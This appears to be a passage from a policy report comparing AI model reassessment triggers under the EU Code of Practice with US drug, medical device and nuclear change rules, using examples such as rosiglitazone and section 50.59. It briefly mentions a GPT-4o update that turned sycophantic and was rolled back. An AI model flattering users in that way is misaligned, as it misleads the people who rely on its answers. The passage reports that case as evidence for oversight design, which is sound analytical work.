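### New evidence about an unchanged model

Now suppose the supplier never switches models. In June a university shows that the original model often leaves allergies out of summaries when a patient's record is very long. The hospital's acceptance test used only short records, so it could not have detected the fault.

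Most clauses in the table do not apply, because nothing has changed. The clause fixing the model version even works against the hospital, since it entitles the supplier to keep supplying the faulty model. A general promise of errors in no more than 3% of summaries would help if the hospital could show that long records push the error rate over that limit.

The EU model clauses come closest to an information trigger. Once the supplier has reason to think that the tool doesn't conform, it must correct the tool, even if it hasn't modified anything. The clauses don't require a new assessment, but the supplier could hardly correct the fault without testing the tool on long records. This trigger resembles the Code's "reasonable grounds to believe", but the hospital can enforce it directly.

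A hospital could also write a more exact clause. After learning of credible evidence that the tool would fail an agreed test, the supplier might have 10 days to report it and 30 days to run the test. The hospital could add long records to the test as soon as it read the university's paper.

The supplier can report only what it knows, and it may know less than the developer. If the developer discovers the fault, the supplier would need a similar clause in its contract with the developer to hear about it, and a small supplier on standard terms has little power to obtain one. The Code doesn't solve this problem, because the supplier would see at most a summary of an updated Model Report, and a fault that harms individual patients may not count as a systemic risk.

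## How drug, medical device and nuclear rules define the same triggers

A drug company that learned of a fault as serious as the missing allergies would have to tell a regulator, regardless of its contracts with hospitals. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and nuclear plants have decades of experience deciding which discoveries and changes reopen a safety decision. The rules in those fields settle several points that the AI rules leave to the developer.

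### New safety information about a drug

US drug law defines "new safety information" in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. These strategies are extra precautions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require, such as limiting a drug to certified pharmacies. The information must come from a clinical trial, an adverse event report, a post-approval study, peer-reviewed biomedical literature, the government's system for analysing data on drugs in use, or other scientific data that the FDA considers appropriate.

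The information usually concerns a serious risk, such as a risk of death, hospitalisation, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. The regulator must have become aware of the risk after it approved the drug, required a strategy, or last assessed that strategy. The finding may rest on "a new analysis of existing information", so it can count as new even if all the trials behind it are old.

A risk already on the label counts as unexpected if it turns out to be more severe, more specific or more common than the label indicates. Colorado's repealed AI Act would arguably not have covered that kind of change, because its definition required a new risk.

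The statute also specifies that the regulator must be aware of the risk, whereas the EU's Code does not specify whose awareness counts. The officials who decide whether to require a strategy must be at least as senior as those who can approve a drug. If they require one, the company normally has 120 days to propose it.

The FDA can also order a new label because of new safety information, including evidence that a drug works less well than expected, according to FDA draft guidance on label changes. The company then has 30 days to propose new wording or explain in writing why the label should not change.

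A trigger based on the regulator's awareness works only if companies pass on what they know. Article 23 of the EU's 2001 directive on medicines requires them to promptly give the regulator any new information that might influence its evaluation of a medicine's benefits and risks. This includes positive and negative results from studies of unapproved uses.

"Might influence" is a much lower threshold than the Code's "materially undermined". The threshold can be low because the company only has to send the information, and the regulator decides what to do. Under such a duty, the developer in the break-in example would have sent the university's paper to the AI Office in June without first having to decide whether it was material.

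### Rosiglitazone, from signal to label change

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia, in 1999. In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a combined analysis of 42 trials. Patients on the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). The drug had not changed, and Nissen and Wolski had not run a new trial.

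The FDA issued a safety alert the same day. In July its outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems caused by poor blood supply, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. In November the label gained a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on US drug labels, about that risk.

That took six months from publication, but the FDA had already received a similar combined analysis from the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, in 2006. That analysis put the increase in risk at about 31%. A regulator can be slow to act on a signal even when the company reports it.

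In September 2007, between the advisers' vote and the new warning, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes. In 2010 the FDA used its new powers to restrict rosiglitazone to a small group of patients. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a fresh review of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs.

The 2007 analysis justified a reassessment even though later evidence pointed the other way. An AI developer could likewise accept that an outside result requires a new assessment without conceding that the result is right.

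### When a changed device needs a new submission

Before selling many kinds of medical device in the United States, a manufacturer must file a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. It must file another before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the intended use.

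FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. It gives manufacturers a procedure rather than a numerical threshold, starting with the purpose of the change. A change meant to significantly improve safety will probably need a new submission, because the test covers good effects as well as bad ones.

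For other changes, the manufacturer assesses every new risk and every change in an existing risk, including unintended ones. An upgrade to the operating system, for example, might disrupt the software that controls the device's hardware. The manufacturer then works through a flowchart, which in simplified form asks:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
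2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively control?
4. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm?
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that the intended use depends on?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the manufacturer documents its decision and goes ahead. If the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is yes, it normally has to make a new submission.

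Questions 2 and 3 would be useful for AI models with little rewording. OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update would have passed under question 2, because it restored an earlier version. Connecting a model to a command line would probably require a new assessment under question 3.

In older guidance, the FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version it most recently cleared, and to file when either a single change or "the sum of the incremental changes" crosses the threshold. Under this approach, the developer in the earlier example, whose five updates raise a cyberattack score from 40 to 50, would have to compare the fifth update with the original score of 40, which the Code only arguably requires.

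Manufacturers make the first decision themselves, as AI developers do. But FDA quality rules require them to review, approve and document design changes even when no submission is necessary, and to show inspectors the records on request.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Software that learns from data may need frequent updates, and a new submission for each one would be slow. In December 2022, Congress added a section on predetermined change control plans to the device law, according to FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). Once a plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each.

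The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan for a device that uses AI describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

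The AI Act's exemption for changes planned in advance has a similar purpose, but the vendor of a hiring tool approves its own plan, whereas the FDA can reject a plan that is too broad before the product goes on sale.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, before the law mentioned such plans. The software guides people without specialist training as they take ultrasound images of the heart. In one trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and expert cardiologists judged whether the images were good enough for a basic assessment. The task suits advance approval because experts can judge images taken with a revised algorithm by the same standard.

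An AI developer could write a comparable plan for one risk. In the break-in example, the plan might allow further training on code as long as the model gets no new tools and solves no more than 40 of the 100 exercises with ten attempts at each. If an updated model solved 41, it would need a full assessment. A regulator could check the number of attempts before the first update, while the developer has no result to defend.

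But a plan protects only against the problems its tests can detect. The GPT-4o update would have satisfied any plan that lacked a test for sycophancy. A heart scanner's purpose is narrow enough that its manufacturer can foresee most of the ways it might fail.

### The eight questions for a nuclear plant

The operator of a US nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under section 50.59 of its rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence. The operator must also be able to answer no to eight questions. Would the change:

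1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident occurs?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions?
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident?
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction?
5. make a different type of accident possible?
6. make a malfunction with a different result possible?
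7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. depart from the methods used in the safety analysis?

Each question refers to the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that it can.

The NRC (1999) set out to allow minimal increases, which could be greater than negligible. Under industry guidance, one way to show that an increase in accident frequency is minimal is to calculate that it does not exceed 10%, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2020), an industry body. With a 10% increase, an accident expected once in 10,000 years would be expected about once in 9,100 years.

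For consequences, the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *NEI 96-07, Appendix C* (2011) applies the 10% to the remaining margin. If the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 5 units and the limit is 25, the margin is 20, so a change can add up to 2 units. If it adds all 2, the margin shrinks to 18 and the next change can add only 1.8. The allowed increase therefore shrinks as the plant approaches its limit, whereas a fixed allowance of 2 points per update is the same for an AI developer at every score.

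The nuclear rule is weaker than the device rule on gradual change because its baseline is the updated safety report, which includes changes the operator has already made under the same rule. Five successive increases of 10% could raise an accident's frequency by 61%, although each would look minimal against the updated baseline.

A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would add fixed limits for operators that choose to rely on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS), gives the limits. Each change would have to add less than 5 × 10^-7 to the yearly frequency of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 10^-4. A plant that started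 at half the limit on the total would need more than 100 such changes to reach it. The NRC's chairman told Power Magazine (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) that the commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

**Changes in the test.** Question 8 requires an operator to get approval to change its calculation method, unless the results are more cautious or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Without this rule, an operator could make a riskier plant look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff in 1997 considered it invalid to compare results from two different methods, so the operator had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same one. The same problem affects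 AI benchmarks. Google warns that its safety results are not comparable between model cards, a situation this rule is meant to prevent.

But the rule can discourage operators from adopting better methods, since they may need a licence amendment to do so. The NRC now proposes to approve an operator's process for validating its calculations and then let the operator change some methods without a separate review.

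### Why the eight questions need a safety analysis

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump with a different make. The safety report identifies the accidents in which the plant needs the pump, how quickly the pump must start, and how much water it must deliver. Engineers can compare the new pump with those figures. The report also lists the accidents that the operator has already evaluated, which engineers need in order to answer question 5 and judge whether an accident is of "a different type".

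The questions don't transfer easily even between reactors. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* summarises NRC guidance on plants whose licences rely more on probabilistic risk assessment. The section 50.59 criteria may not readily apply to these plants, and their operators may have to request exemptions and special licence conditions.

Detailed reports did not prevent disputes about wording either. In 1997 NRC staff proposed new guidance partly because industry practice differed from what they expected (Thompson, 1997, *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*). Two years later the commission rewrote the criteria because operators had applied the old ones inconsistently. Nuclear engineers and their regulator disagreed about a rule they had used for decades, so AI developers will probably disagree about what "material" means too.

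### Baselines, evidence, decisions and records

The older regimes and the Code have comparable parts, but they differ in who decides and what the regulator sees.

| | Drugs (US) | Medical devices (US) | Nuclear plants (US) | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Approval, or the latest decision or assessment on a safety strategy | The most recently cleared device | The safety analysis report, as updated | The Model Report |
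| Evidence | Listed sources, plus other data the FDA accepts | Risk assessment of the change | Analysis by accepted methods | Five example grounds |
| Who decides first | FDA officials | The manufacturer | The operator | The developer |
| Record of a decision not to act | The company's written reasons for opposing a new label | Documents that inspectors can demand | A written evaluation of each change, with a summary sent to the NRC | Key decisions, which the AI Office can request |

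The nuclear column covers only changes to a plant. Under a separate NRC rule, operators have two working days to report information they identify as having significant implications for public health and safety.

The Code already has a written baseline and also covers conditions that the developer stated in advance in its Model Report. Its record-keeping requirements are weaker than the nuclear rule's. A nuclear operator must record why each change made under section 50.59 needed no licence amendment, and must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC therefore sees these decisions even when it has no reason to suspect a problem, while the AI Office has to ask for a developer's records.

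New York could require developers to list their insubstantial updates. This would be a similar record, and it would need no agreed numerical threshold. The list could also cover outside findings. Developers would have to send it more often, perhaps quarterly, since a model can be released and retired within 24 months.

### How far AI can borrow the definitions

In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argue that regulators of the most capable AI models should learn from the FDA, including from its oversight of products after approval. But in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation, if applied simplistically, would suit advanced AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain. They think better testing could overcome some of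 these problems.

The difficulty of defining the product matters most for triggers based on changes to it. A drug is a specified substance at a specified dose, whereas an AI product combines weights with a system prompt, tools and filters, any of which the developer can alter in an afternoon. A rule like those for medical devices would work only if the baseline recorded all of these parts.

The 10% test for nuclear plants requires an estimate of how often accidents happen. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a given AI model will contribute to a serious cyberattack, and a benchmark score is not a substitute for one. A model that solves 70 tasks instead of 35 doesn't necessarily make attacks twice as frequent, because attackers also need motives, targets and time.

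The scores are also too imprecise for such a small threshold. A 10% increase would raise a score of 35% to 38.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with separate sets of tasks, testers would need about 3,000 tasks in each set, far more than most such tests have.

New reactor designs have a milder version of this problem, because they often lack extensive experimental data when their developers first seek a licence. The NRC expects its proposed validation process to help these developers update their methods as data arrive, but ACRS warns that they may find the process hard to use without operating experience. ACRS also says operators would get little guidance on judging whether a change preserves adequate safety margins. It recommends that NRC staff focus on those judgements when they first audit changes that operators approved themselves. Early audits would also suit AI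 developers, because most of their decisions about what is material depend on judgement too.

**AI models change faster than drugs.** A drug can stay chemically identical for decades while evidence accumulates. US law schedules the first assessment of a drug's risk strategy for up to 18 months after approval. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. At that pace, most of the evidence in an assessment at 18 months would concern a model that had already been replaced several times. Advance approval can speed up routine updates, but a major new model would still need its own assessment.

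Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes that AI developers define an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system is meant to work. Carmakers do this for automated driving, for example by limiting a system to motorways in good weather. A hospital could define one for a tool that drafts discharge summaries. But the developer of the general model behind the tool could not define one without excluding most of what its customers want to do, so a test based on intended use would not help it much.

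Drug law handles unplanned use better than device or nuclear rules do. Its definition of an adverse event includes overdose and abuse, and does not require anyone to show that the drug caused the harm. The EU's reporting duty also covers use outside the terms of the authorisation. Regulators can collect this evidence without a complete list of uses, so the drug definition of new information is easier to adapt for AI models than the device or nuclear tests for changes.

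The US definition depends on harm to patients, while the university's June result showed only that a model could break into more networks than its developer thought. A version for AI would also have to count a newly demonstrated ability as evidence of a serious risk, even if nobody had yet used it to hurt anyone.
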